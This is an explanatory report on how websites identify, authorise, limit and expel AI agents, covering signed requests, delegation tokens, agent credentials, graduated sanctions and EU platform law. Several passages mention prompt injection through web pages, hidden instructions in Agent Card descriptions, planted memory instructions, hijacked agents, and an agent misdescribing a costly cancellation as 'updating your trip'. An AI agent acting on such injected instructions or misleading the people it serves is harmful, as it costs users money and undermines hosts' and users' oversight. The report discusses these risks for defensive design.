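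The last two causes are technical. The host's copy of Google's address list may be out of date, or a machine in front of the website may remove the original address, the agent's name or the signature before the website can check them.

A host may believe it has admitted an agent while customers find that the agent can't finish a purchase. The only reliable test is to send an agent all the way from the first search to the confirmation.

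Google asks hosts to skip bot challenges for requests they have verified. Skipping a CAPTCHA makes sense, since Google-Agent already identifies itself as a bot. But a hotel should still ask a guest to confirm a cancellation, because Google's signature doesn't show that the guest wants to cancel.

### What a valid signature leaves open

In Web Bot Auth, the visitor supplies the address where the host looks up the visitor's keys. Anyone can register a domain that resembles Meta's, publish keys there and produce valid signatures. The host must therefore use another source, such as the operator's documentation or a list from someone who vouches for the address, to confirm which operator it belongs to.

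The signer may also be a different company from the agent's operator. Many agents use a browser that runs in another company's cloud. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a class of "signed agents". Users direct these agents, but the company that provides the infrastructure or remote browser signs their requests. A shop that blocks this company because of one bad agent would also block every other agent that uses the company's browsers.

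The draft lets the agent and the remote browser each add a signature, and the browser's signature can cover the agent's. The host can then see that the browser forwarded a request that the agent signed. But the host can't tell whether the agent's operator authorised the browser to act for it, because the draft leaves delegation to other standards.

A host that knows which operator sent an agent still knows nothing about the user. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that hide the user from the server. If one person uses a popular agent to commit fraud, a shop that knows only the operator must either put up with the fraud or block all of the operator's users. In *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, Rijo (2026) reports that a site can now use a "Hashed User ID", a scrambled account identifier, to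 act on a single account behind a shared agent.

Giving each user a personal signing key would solve this problem but create a worse one, because any site could recognise the same person by their key. Meunier and Major recommend keys that represent a company or a role instead. This protects a user of Muse or Google-Agent, who is one of millions behind the same name. It does much less for someone who runs a private agent from a personal domain, since every signed request would point to them. After attending the IETF's San Francisco meeting, where identifying agents was a recurring theme, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why anyone wants to identify agents and what it means for the people they act for.

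Like other credentials, a valid signature is no evidence of the user's instructions or of good conduct. The host also can't be sure that an AI system is involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) compares this to an ordinary account, where a correct password shows control of the account but a program may be typing it. Most shops won't care whether a language model chose the product, as long as somebody is responsible for the order, but a service meant only for agents might care a good deal.

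### Agents in the user's own browser

Web Bot Auth works best for agents like Muse that run on the operator's machines, where the operator can guard the private key. An agent in the user's own browser, such as Perplexity's Assistant in Comet, sends its requests from the user's home IP address under an ordinary browser's name. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) explains that a host can't use the address or browser name to tell such an agent from its user, and that some agents don't identify themselves at all.

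The operator could have the browser sign its requests, but a private key installed on millions of laptops would soon leak. The operator's servers could more safely produce each signature and send it to the laptop, but this would add a step to every request and let the operator see which sites the user's agent visits. In many cases the operator can already see this. For example, Comet sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers.

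A host can also look for agents by their behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents they tested from people and from one another. They caution that future agents may behave more like people. Behaviour gives the host only a probability, and the host could mistake a person who types unusually or uses assistive software for an agent.

Hosts therefore cannot use a technical sign to force a local agent to reveal itself. Meunier and Major tell them not to draw conclusions from a missing signature, because most web requests, whether from people or programs, are unsigned.

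### Why an operator may prefer not to say

Operators have been slow to identify their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that 21 of 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Six used browser-like names and home or local IP addresses, and only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. More companies have since begun signing requests. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) names OpenAI, Google, Cloudflare itself and Amazon's cloud division, AWS.

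*Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta also began signing some of its Muse agent's requests, and those of a Meta search crawler, around 12 October. This was about three weeks after Amazon blocked Muse and complained that it did not identify itself. Meta had announced nothing, but Jérôme Segura of DataDome, a bot-detection company, noticed the signatures. By the end of the month, Meta was still signing relatively few requests.

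Amazon's continued blocking of Muse in November is a weak test of whether identification helps, because Muse identified itself only part of the time. There will be a fairer test if Meta signs all of Muse's requests.

According to Cloudflare, some large platforms identify themselves because they value predictable access. Others, it says, avoid doing so because they expect hosts to block them, or because they act for people who would have been anonymous if they had visited the site themselves. Cloudflare sees no meaningful difference between an assistant that books concert tickets and a person who books them by hand.

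In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) tested whether websites refuse agents that give their names or send them different pages. They requested pages from the 10,000 most popular websites, using the same software each time and changing only the user-agent string. They also loaded each page several times as an ordinary Chrome browser to measure how much it changed on its own. When the software gave the name of ChatGPT's page-fetching tool, 74% of sites returned the same page as they did for Chrome, 5% returned a different page and 21% refused the request. Sites refused requests under the names of AI products 18–28% of the time, compared with 5.7% for an unknown bot's name and 0.5% for Firefox.

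A site that looked for the researchers' address on OpenAI's list was right to reject them, because they were not OpenAI. So not all of these refusals were penalties for honesty. Such checks could also explain why the unknown bot did better, since sites had no list to check it against.

In a second test, which better estimates the real penalty, Chen and colleagues used a genuine Claude fetcher, running from one of Anthropic's published addresses, to request pages. It received 77% of the pages that hosts had refused to their imitation. Hosts refused it the other 23% even though they could have verified it. Most of the penalty in this test therefore fell on agents that could not prove their names, but some fell on a genuine one. The study excluded login, search and basket pages, where hosts may well be stricter.

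Some hosts will refuse a small operator's agent if it gives a name they can't verify, but nearly all of them will answer if it calls itself Chrome. The operator can't easily learn the rules in advance, because 88% of the observed refusals did not appear in the site's robots.txt file. Chen and colleagues found that a few companies that filter traffic for many websites were responsible for most of the refusals, so some site owners may not know that their sites are refusing anyone.

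An agent that identifies itself also risks getting a different page from the one its user would see. A shop could show it a higher price or leave out the cheapest model, and the user, who reads only the agent's answer, couldn't tell. The researchers found that pages with content written only for agents were rare, so refusal is the more common problem for now.

At an IETF meeting, a presentation on reCAPTCHA, Google's bot-detection service, described agents as "guilty by association" because abuse often involves automation, but argued that the incentives of users, agents and sites align. Users want to automate their tasks, agents need to complete them, and sites want the users. This argument fits Shopify's merchants better than Amazon, which also wants people to see its advertisements.

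Hosts can reward agents for identifying themselves. In the forum thread *Aggressive bot detection with 429 errors AJAX Cart API*, developers whose tools ran into Shopify's limits on rapid shopping-basket requests were advised to use Web Bot Auth so that Shopify could verify them. A hotel could similarly allow 30 searches a minute to operators that sign their requests and five to visitors it can't identify. A person searching by hand would rarely notice the lower limit. When something went wrong with a signed agent, the hotel would know whom to contact.

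## Credentials for the agent's user, powers and conduct

A hotel can use the signature on a request to identify the operator that sent an agent, but not to learn which guest the agent serves, whether that guest agreed to a cancellation, or how the agent is likely to behave. Researchers and standards groups have proposed credentials for all three, but those for the guest's permission are much more developed than those for the agent's conduct.

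### Agent IDs and registries

Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each running instance of an AI system, such as a single conversation with a chatbot, should have its own identifier. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up information such as safety certifications, and an investigator could use it to find out whom to contact after an accident. They compared this to aviation, where an identifier can pick out a particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other 747s.

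An instance that has existed for ten minutes has little history of its own. The identifier is more useful after something goes wrong, because the hotel can tell the operator which instance misbehaved.

Later proposals rely more on registration. The licence-plate scheme of Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, for example, depends on a registry. Otsuka and colleagues report that Singapore's cybersecurity agency has called on organisations to keep registries of the agents they trust, and that China keeps an official record of each registered AI service offered to the public. Neither measure would identify most of the agents that visit a hotel's website, because Singapore's registries belong to individual organisations and China's record covers services rather than the agents people run on them.

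### Three tokens for one flight

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extended OAuth so that a service can check that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. Suppose Ana wants her agent to buy a flight from Boston to Lisbon by Friday for at most $600.

Ana signs in to an identity provider, a company such as Google that confirms people's identities to other websites. The provider issues a user token that identifies her. She also registers her agent with the provider, a step her software can automate. The resulting agent token contains the agent's identifier and perhaps details such as its known limitations.

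Ana then signs a delegation token containing the route, the $600 limit and the Friday deadline. It also contains a hash of each of the other two tokens (a short code computed from the token's contents). The hashes prevent anyone from attaching her permission to a different person's agent.

The agent presents the tokens to the airline, which checks the signatures and hashes, makes sure Ana has not revoked her permission, and compares the purchase with her limits. The airline then sells the agent a $580 ticket and charges the card Ana has stored with it. If the agent tries to add a $60 bag, the total comes to $640 and the airline refuses.

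With the delegation token, a hijacked agent can still pick a bad flight, but the airline won't sell it one for $6,000, because that exceeds Ana's limit. If Ana had instead typed the limit into the agent's instructions and given it her card number, only the agent would be enforcing the limit, and a malicious web page might trick it into spending more.

The token protects Ana only if its limits match what she asked for. She probably said something like "a cheap flight, not too early", and software has to turn that into rules an airline can check. South and colleagues suggest that a language model write the rules and the user review them, but they admit that users may miss subtle errors. If the model leaves out "not too early" and Ana doesn't notice, her signature on the rules is still valid. Few people manage their own signing keys, so her operator or identity provider would probably sign for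 her when she pressed a button. The airline would then have to trust that the company had shown her the same limits it signed.

The tokens could also matter in court. Under the law of agency, a person can be bound by what a reasonable outsider believed their representative was allowed to do, even if that person never allowed it. An airline that had seen Ana's $600 limit would struggle to argue that it believed she had authorised $900.

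### Agents that look like their users

Most services don't receive anything like these tokens. South (2025) found that services often log an agent's actions as the user's own. If a guest disputes a cancellation, the hotel can't tell from such a log whether the guest or the agent cancelled. South's paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards, recommends access tokens that name both the user and the agent.

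According to the paper, existing methods work well when one company controls the agent, the accounts and the tools. For example, an employer can give its agent access to the sales database and withdraw that access later. The methods work less well when the agent visits services that have no relationship with the employer. Some services that use the Model Context Protocol have dealt with this by letting any program register itself and receive credentials immediately. This is convenient, but South warns that it creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to a real developer or company.

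Asking users to approve every step doesn't work either. A marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget around may set off hundreds of requests within seconds, and would soon approve them without reading. South would let the user set a budget and other limits in advance, and send an approval request to the user's phone only when the agent tries something unusual. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that phone approvals can keep up with autonomous agents. Phone approvals probably can keep up with hotel bookings, since a guest makes only a few a year.

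For purchases, Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds signed evidence of what the user wanted. An "Intent Mandate" records the original instruction, and a "Cart Mandate" records approval of the specific purchase. If the user approved the task in advance, the agent may produce the Cart Mandate itself when the purchase meets the recorded conditions. The shop then has good evidence of what the user asked for, but no evidence that the user saw the final cart.

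### AAuth and the person server

Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, thinks agents need a new protocol. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes that each user choose a "person server", which represents the user to every service their agents visit. The latest draft, from September 2026, is an individual proposal that the IETF has not adopted, and developers have so far built mostly exploratory versions.

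Suppose an agent needs to change a guest's hotel booking. It asks the guest's person server for a token that identifies the guest to this hotel. On the first visit, the server should ask the guest to approve. The hotel may accept this token for viewing the booking, but for changing it, the hotel returns a signed description of the access the agent needs. The agent sends this description to the person server, which gets the guest's consent and issues a second token that permits the change.

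The agent may add its own explanation of why it needs access, and it could describe a cancellation with a $200 penalty as "updating your trip". The person server must therefore keep the agent's explanation visibly separate from the hotel's description.

Hardt offers hosts five ways to admit an agent. In the simplest, the host learns only which agent is calling. In another, the host runs its own login and learns both the agent and the user. The other three rely on the person server, and the tokens the host reads identify neither the agent nor the company behind it.

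Hardt leaves them out on purpose. A guest who switches to another company's agent keeps the same history with the hotel, and the hotel can't favour one company's agents over another's. If Amazon used one of these three methods, its website could not single out Muse. Leaving them out protects users from a host that wants to exclude a competitor, but it also prevents a host from acting on a real security flaw in one company's agents.

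But the host chooses the method, so if it wants to accredit particular agents, it can require one that identifies them. It can also set up a separate policy server, which does receive the agent's identity. AAuth would therefore do little to open a large marketplace whose operator didn't want it open.

A host that accepts person servers also has to decide which ones to trust. Any person server can vouch for a user without prior arrangement, and its token shows only that the same person has returned, not that the server checked the person's legal identity.

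### How permissions shrink along a chain

An agent that plans a trip may pass the hotel booking to a specialist agent, which may pass the payment to a third. Each should receive only the authority its part of the task requires. The table traces an invented trip to Lisbon.

| Who delegates to whom | Permitted action | Money | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user to a travel agent | Book a flight and a hotel in Lisbon | $1,200 | Friday, 6 p.m. |
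| The travel agent to a hotel-booking agent | Reserve one room in Lisbon | $500 | Thursday, 2 p.m. |
| The hotel-booking agent to a payment agent | Pay the chosen hotel once | $480 | Thursday, 11:10 a.m., ten minutes after the request |

A thief who hijacks the payment agent can only pay this hotel up to $480 within ten minutes. The thief can't book a flight, because the hotel-booking agent never had permission to book flights and so couldn't pass it on.

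Making each limit smaller than the one above it still doesn't keep total spending within the original limit. Suppose the travel agent buys a $650 flight and gives $500 to one hotel-booking agent. That commits $1,150 of its $1,200. If it gives another $500 to a second hotel-booking agent to compare offers, each grant is still below $1,200, but together with the flight they come to $1,650. What an agent spends, plus everything it passes on, must not exceed what it received, and somebody has to keep a running total to enforce this.

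A central server can track the agents' total spending if every agent has to request each new token from it. This also makes permissions easier to cancel, but every request takes longer. With other token designs, such as macaroons and biscuits, an agent can add restrictions to its own token and pass it on without contacting anyone, and later recipients can't remove those restrictions. But agents with separate copies can't tell how much the others have spent, so these tokens are better suited to limiting actions and time than to enforcing a shared budget.

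Otsuka and colleagues found that services have no common vocabulary for permissions, so even simple comparisons between companies can fail. If one company has a permission called "manage bookings" and another has one called "edit orders", a computer can't tell whether the second is narrower. They also found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace the chain back to the user.

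South and Hardt disagree about whether a service needs to see the whole chain. South wants the last service to be able to verify every step back to the user, so that it doesn't have to trust the agent contacting it. Hardt removed the list of earlier agents from AAuth, arguing that a service can't evaluate companies it has never dealt with and doesn't need to know which tools a person uses. In AAuth, the person server approves and records each step.

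Hardt also rejects the rule that permissions must always shrink. That rule would block an ordinary flight purchase, in which the booking service asks a payment processor to charge a card, because neither the user nor the first agent could charge it directly. AAuth applies the rule to time limits, so no token may outlast the one before it. For everything else, the person server judges whether the request fits the task the user approved. This is more flexible, but a hotel at the end of the chain has to trust the judgement of a server it didn't choose. For payments, the hotel would do better to insist on a signed spending limit that it can check itself.

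### When one agent admits another

Like a host, the travel agent in this example has to decide whether to trust the hotel-booking agent. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) helps the travel agent find candidates. Each agent's operator publishes an Agent Card, a file at a standard web address that lists the agent's name, its skills, where to reach it and how to sign in.

A hypothetical agent, RoomFinder, might have a card that lists "hotel booking" as a skill and names a well-known travel company as its operator. If the operator signs the card, the travel agent can confirm that nobody has altered it since, but not that RoomFinder is good at booking hotels or that the signing key belongs to the travel company. Otsuka and colleagues point out that no third party attests to what a card contains, so a malicious operator can publish whatever it likes. The travel agent's model also reads the card's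 descriptions, which could contain hidden instructions.

Mistakes can be expensive when agents handle claims or payments. South and colleagues give the example of a hospital's agent that submits a claim to an insurer's agent. An impostor could submit false claims in the hospital's name, and an insurer worried about impostors might reject real ones. Each agent therefore needs proof of whom the other represents. A delegation token from the hospital would provide this proof, unlike an Agent Card.

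The travel agent must also pass on its user's restrictions. In another of their examples, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies with the limits as it understands them, such as read-only access to two columns of a particular dataset, and the user or the first agent approves these before work starts. This catches misunderstandings but doesn't stop a dishonest agent from reading more, so it is safer for the database to refuse to release the other columns.

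Registries of tools and services create a similar problem, because an agent may find a service there that its user has never heard of. South suggests that the agent pause and ask the user before it connects or shares any data. Asking would be tiresome for a weather forecast but reasonable before the agent sends passport details to an unknown hotel-booking service.

### Who could issue the credentials

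Meta can easily sign a credential for Muse, and it knows more about Muse than anyone else. But it also has an obvious interest in describing Muse favourably, so a host may prefer a credential issued by a third party.

In October 2025 Visa announced the Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets a shop check a signature to see whether Visa has approved an agent. Visa's *From bot to buyer* explains that older fraud filters often block agents because their purchases look suspicious. A shop that recognises approved agents could let them through and keep its filter for other buyers.

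Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* shows merchants how to check the signature, but it does not explain what an operator must do to be approved or who pays when an approved agent buys the wrong thing. A merchant can therefore confirm that Visa trusts an agent but can't judge how far to rely on that trust. Visa has good reason to keep fraud down, but it also earns money when agents pay by card.

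Cloudflare checks signatures for the websites it protects. It also runs its own agents that sign their requests, so it may have to judge its competitors' agents. A government registry would have less of a conflict of interest, but it would be slower to set up and might apply only within one country. The table compares these issuers. Its entries on liability are general because liability would depend on the contract and the country.

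| Issuer | What it checks | Who pays | Whom a host could sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | Its own agents and users, by its own standards | The operator | The operator, if the host can find it and prove a broken contract or a false statement |
| Cloudflare | Who signed the request, and whether it recognises that signer | Mostly the websites that buy its services | Cloudflare, though service contracts usually cap damages |
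| Visa | Whether the agent meets its conditions for approval | Probably merchants and banks, through card fees | Usually the operator, because most shops have their contract with a bank and not with Visa |
| A public registry | Whatever the law requires, such as a legal name and insurance | Operators or taxpayers | The registered operator, and the registry only if the law allows it |
| A decentralised registry | Sometimes only that the registrant holds a key | The registrants | Possibly nobody except the registrant |

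A host would normally want to sue the operator, which usually has more control over the agent than the issuer does. Otsuka and colleagues found no country with a liability framework designed for autonomous agents, but the companies behind them can be held liable under ordinary law. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer, though the airline argued that it wasn't liable.

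The issuer matters more when the operator has disappeared or has no money. European law already makes issuers of certificates such as those that payment companies show to banks liable for damage they cause, deliberately or through negligence, by breaking the rules for issuers. An officially approved issuer that breaks a rule must prove that it was not at fault. Issuers of agent credentials would probably charge more if they accepted the same liability, but hosts would have a better reason to believe them.

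No issuer of agent credentials is yet widely trusted, so an operator has no single credential that nearly every host would accept. Otsuka and colleagues found that when an agent arrives from another organisation, the service usually has no existing reason to trust whoever issued the agent's credentials. Companies that sell identity products for agents also use incompatible formats and rely on different authorities. Websites have a better system. Browsers come with a list of trusted certificate issuers, so a shop's certificate works for nearly every visitor.

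### Can a credential certify behaviour?

Some credentials describe what an agent can and can't do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a text-only agent to review a patient's records. The agent can't process a video assessment in the records, and the doctor overlooks its routine warning that it didn't use everything. If the agent's credential had listed this limitation, the records system could have asked a person to watch the video. A limitation like this is easy to test and remains accurate until the operator adds video support.

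Certifying that an agent will behave well is much harder. Suppose a tester watches an agent make 1,000 bookings without a serious mistake. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of this would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. The test can therefore only rule out, with the usual 95% confidence, rates above about three failures per thousand. At 100,000 bookings a day, that rate would mean 300 serious mistakes a day. The calculation also assumes that real bookings resemble the test, and attackers who plant malicious instructions will try to create situations the test didn't cover.

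The agent may also change after the test. If testing takes two weeks and the operator updates the agent every week, the certificate will always describe a version the operator has already replaced. The operator could promise to retest after important changes, but even a small change to the instructions can matter, and the host wouldn't see it.

To detect changes, one framework that Otsuka and colleagues describe includes a hash of the model and its software version in the agent's identity document, so any change to the model invalidates the identity. But the agent's instructions, its tools and the web pages it reads can change while the model stays the same. The host also can't tell from outside whether the operator is running the model it hashed. Special hardware could attest to which model is running, but that wouldn't show what the model will do next.

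Another reason tools are difficult to certify is that nobody outside an agent's own system can see which tools it uses there. In AAuth a user can approve a list of tools for an agent, but Hardt therefore treats this list as a record and not a control. The company that runs the agent could enforce the list, but the user still has to trust it to do so.

A certificate can reliably show what a named tester found about a particular version of an agent on a particular date. A hotel could reasonably use this to decide which agents to try first, but it should keep its own spending limits.

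### What credentials reveal about users

Credentials that help a hotel recognise an agent can also help companies track its user. In AAuth's simplest method, the agent shows the same identifier everywhere. Each agent belongs to one person, so a hotel, a pharmacy and a bookshop could combine their records and learn a good deal about that person without knowing who they are by name.

The usual remedy, which Poppy uses, is to give each host a different identifier for the user. The hotel might know Ana as 4821 and the pharmacy might know her as 9307. The hotel can still recognise her when she returns.

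Separate identifiers help less if the agent signs with the same key everywhere. Hardt acknowledges that in AAuth two hosts could compare the keys and discover that 4821 and 9307 use the same agent. An agent could use a different key for each host, but its operator would then have many more keys to manage.

Separate identifiers also don't hide anything from the company that issues them. An identity provider may be able to see every service an agent visits, and a person server also sees what the agent asks to do there. Hardt responds that users choose their person server and can change it. That helps people who know enough to choose, but many will probably accept whichever one their operator suggests.

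Verifiable credentials avoid some of this. They are signed statements in a standard format that a user keeps in a digital wallet and shows directly to a host, so the issuer need not know about each visit. Some let the user reveal only part of the statement. With a zero-knowledge proof, a guest could show that she is over 18 without giving the hotel her name or date of birth. South and colleagues note that these credentials need more work to match the well-tested renewal and revocation methods of ordinary sign-in systems.

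Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* describes how an approved agent can pass customer and payment identifiers to a shop, which can use them to recognise the customer or fill in forms. Sharing this information is often appropriate at checkout, since a shop needs a name and address to deliver a sofa, but it would be excessive for an agent that is only comparing prices.

Privacy also has a drawback for hosts. If every hotel knows Ana by a different identifier, a hotel she has cheated can't easily warn the others. Hardt makes an exception for organisations. Their agents may show the same organisation name everywhere, so that a host can refuse an organisation whose agents abuse its service. AAuth has no equivalent for individuals, so each hotel has to judge an individual guest mainly on its own experience.

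## Deciding whom to expel and by what procedure

When an AI agent makes a fraudulent hotel booking, the fault may lie with the guest, a thief who hijacked the agent, the software, or the operator that released it. The hotel has to decide which of them to ban, and how much warning and explanation it owes them. A foreign ministry expelling a diplomat has a simpler choice, because it can name the person it wants to leave.

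### Five possible targets

A session is one visit by an agent and ends when the agent leaves or its session token expires. An instance is one running copy of the agent and may open many sessions. A user may have several instances working under the same delegation, thousands of users may run the same software version, and an operator may have several versions in use. A host could cut off any of these.

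| Target | Evidence that would justify it | Who loses access without fault | How easily someone can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | A single burst of odd behaviour, such as 50 failed attempts to open other people's bookings | The user, who has to start the task again | In seconds, by opening another session |
| One agent instance | The same copy misbehaves in several sessions, perhaps because someone has planted instructions in its memory | The user, until the operator starts a clean copy | In minutes |
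| One user's delegation | Stolen cards or disputed payments that follow the user from one instance to the next | Family or colleagues who share the account, or the user if a thief has taken it over | With a new account, and usually a new card and phone number |
| One software version | Many unrelated users' agents make the same error, which is rare in other versions | Every honest user of that version | In hours, though the next version may have the same flaw |
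| The whole operator | The operator ignores reports, hides its agents or lies about them | All its honest users | Slowly for a famous company, quickly for one that can start again under a new name |

The host should normally act against the narrowest target that will stop the harm, but it must be able to identify that target. An operator's signature alone doesn't identify a user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends an identity record that covers the instance, the operator, the person who authorised the task and the tools available to the agent. Honest operators have a reason to supply these details, because the host can then punish one bad user without punishing the operator's other users.

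A broad expulsion can also hurt companies outside the dispute. In August 2020 Apple removed the game Fortnite from its app store because Epic Games had added its own payment system. Apple also threatened to close Epic's other developer accounts, including the one for Unreal Engine, software that many studios use to build games. A federal judge let Apple keep Fortnite out but temporarily stopped it from acting against Unreal Engine, writing that the companies' dispute "should not create havoc to bystanders".

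### An operator with 200 fraudulent agents

Suppose an operator has 1,000,000 users at a large shop, each with one agent, and 200 of the agents commit fraud in a month. If the shop expels the operator, 999,800 honest users lose their agents. The shop should also compare the operator's fraud rate, two in 10,000, with that of its other customers. If three in 10,000 people who shop by hand commit fraud in a month, this operator's agents commit fraud less often than people do.

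The shop may still find expulsion profitable. Suppose each fraud costs it $300, for a total of $60,000, and each honest user brings it $1 of profit a month, for a total of just under $1 million. Expulsion pays if fewer than about 6% of the honest users stop buying once they have to shop by hand. A dominant marketplace might lose fewer than that, while a small shop that people only found through their agents could lose nearly all of them. The calculation leaves out the inconvenience to users, which costs the shop nothing.

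Expelling only the fraudulent users is fairer, but the shop first has to find them. Suppose its fraud filter catches 95% of fraudulent agents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest ones. It will flag 190 fraudulent agents and about 1,000 honest ones, so about five in six of the users it expelled on this evidence would be innocent.

The shop could instead stop the 1,190 flagged agents from buying and ask each user to confirm the last purchase in its own app. If 90% of the fraudsters and 2% of the honest users fail this check, and the two checks make unrelated mistakes, the shop would suspend 171 fraudsters and 20 honest users. It would miss 29 fraudsters. The second check would cut the number of wrongly suspended users from 1,000 to 20, and the other 980 would lose only a few minutes.

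The shop should also look for a common cause. Suppose 150 of the 200 agents run a version released last week, which only 100,000 of the million users have. The fraud rate among those users is 0.15%, about 27 times the rate among everyone else. Attackers have probably found a weakness in the version, and the 150 users may be victims. Closing their accounts would punish them without fixing the weakness. The shop should suspend the version and tell the operator, which may be able to move everyone back to the old one the same day.

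Two hundred cases alone can't justify expelling the operator. What it does after the shop reports them is better evidence. The shop has little reason to expel an operator that closes the fraudulent accounts within two days and has 20 cases the next month, but good reason to expel one that doesn't answer and has 400.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms, uses similar reasoning for people who keep posting plainly illegal material. Under Article 23, a platform must warn them and then suspend them for a reasonable period. It must consider the number of violations, their share of everything the person posted, their seriousness and, where possible, the person's intent.

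### From a warning to expulsion

A host can respond in five steps of increasing severity: a warning, a rate limit, read-only access, suspension and expulsion.

A warning is often enough for an ordinary bug. A useful one lists the times of the incidents, the session numbers, the rule the agent broke and a deadline for a reply. The host should send it to a person at the operator. If the host only returns an error message to the agent, the agent may try again another way, and nobody at the operator may ever read the message.

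With a rate limit, the host might cut an operator from 30 searches a minute to five. This helps when agents overload the site but does little against fraud, since each of the 200 agents needs to make only one purchase. Read-only access works better against fraud, because agents can't buy or cancel anything, but it doesn't help if the agent's offence was reading things it shouldn't.

Suspension stops all access until a set date or until the operator meets a stated condition, such as fixing the faulty version. Expulsion ends access with no promise to restore it, and an operator that wants to come back has to apply as a newcomer would.

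The host need not start with the mildest step. If a thief steals an operator's signing key, the host should suspend the key at once, even though the operator may have done nothing wrong. If the host suspects fraud, it should immediately limit the agent to read-only access. It can also reverse the steps to restore a repaired agent's access, letting it look up orders for a week, then make purchases of up to $50, then resume normal use. Operators have more reason to admit a fault if they know their agents can regain access.

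### Why a suspended agent's records should survive

Surapani and colleagues propose four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. They designed these for organisations that manage their own agents, but a host could use them too. The host knows a registered agent but may not yet have admitted it. It can warn an active agent, limit its rate of requests or restrict it to read-only access. It can also suspend an agent, which allows for its return, or retire it permanently.

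A host may revoke an agent's access even if the agent has done nothing wrong. Surapani and colleagues list several reasons for revocation, including a finished task, a changed model, a leaked credential, unusual patterns of requests and a detected prompt injection. An agent that has finished its task can retire with a clean record, and the host should write down the reason so that nobody later mistakes it for an expelled one. An agent should also be reviewed again when it gets a new tool. If an operator gives a calendar-reading agent access to payments, Surapani and colleagues would have someone approve the agent again, even if its code hasn't changed.

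Revoking an agent's access without deleting its records preserves evidence for later disputes. Suppose a hotel suspends an agent on 3 March and deletes its account and logs. In May a guest disputes a $540 booking, which card networks often allow for about 120 days. The hotel can no longer prove which agent made the booking or what the guest approved, so it will probably lose the money. The deletion also hurts the agent's operator if it appeals against the suspension, because the logs might have cleared the agent.

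The host also needs the records to recognise repeat offences and to complete transactions the agent started. A customer whose agent ordered a sofa the day before being suspended still expects the sofa or a refund, and should be able to arrange either one without the agent. But European data protection law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, so a host might keep proof of transactions until the time for disputes has passed and delete browsing history much sooner.

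### Reasons, complaints and notice in European law

A government does not have to explain why it declares a diplomat persona non grata, but European law requires much more of an online platform that removes a user.

The DSA requires a service that stores users' content to give a statement of reasons when it restricts or closes an account because of something the user provided. The statement must cover the facts, the rule the user broke, how long the restriction lasts, whether software made the decision and how to challenge it. On all but the smallest platforms, the user then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint. A user who is still unhappy can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The body normally decides within 90 days and charges the user little or nothing, but the platform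 doesn't have to accept the result.

The platform-to-business (P2B) regulation of 2019 protects companies that sell to consumers through marketplaces, app stores and similar services. A platform must give such a business its reasons by the time a suspension takes effect. It must give 30 days' notice before closing the account, unless, for example, the business has repeatedly broken the terms. Amazon once reserved the right to close sellers' accounts immediately and without giving reasons. It gave up that right in 2019, after Germany's competition authority investigated.

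P2B remains in force, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing it as part of its Digital Omnibus package. BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth* explains that the Commission wants to remove rules that overlap with newer laws, including the DSA. Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands replied in their *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus* that the overlap is only partial, because the DSA complaint system deals only with illegal content and alleged breaches of the platform's terms. Under P2B, a business can also complain about a technical fault. That would matter to an operator whose agent keeps failing at a CAPTCHA that the platform meant to switch off.

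The Commission would keep the articles on reasons, notice and complaints until the end of 2032. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft that member governments discussed in May, appears to keep them without an end date but drop the articles on mediation. The governments agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October. The European Parliament did not yet have one (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), and Parliament and the Council must negotiate before anything changes. Parliament may well resist the repeal, since amendments from its legal affairs committee opposed it in June (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers seek to preserve data rules, oppose repeal of business regulation*).

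### Why most agent operators fall outside these laws

Neither law mentions AI agents, and an operator like Meta probably can't use either one against a marketplace that blocks its agent. P2B protects businesses that offer goods or services to consumers through a platform, under a contract with it. Meta's agent, Muse, helps people buy on Amazon, but Meta sells nothing there through Muse and has no contract with Amazon that allows the agent on the site.

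The DSA is a less clear case. It protects any person or company that uses a platform, which could include an operator whose computers load the pages. But the duty to give reasons applies when the platform objects to information the user provided, such as a listing or a review. Amazon instead objects to how Muse enters and what it can see. Meta could argue that an order form also counts as information its user provided, but that stretches a rule written for content moderation.

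Whether a platform must give an agent's operator reasons and notice depends on the operator's role. A company that distributes its agent through an app store is a business user of that store, so the store must give it both. A merchant who uses an agent to manage listings on a marketplace is also a business user. If the marketplace closes the merchant's account because the agent posted false prices, it must explain the decision to the merchant but not to the agent's operator.

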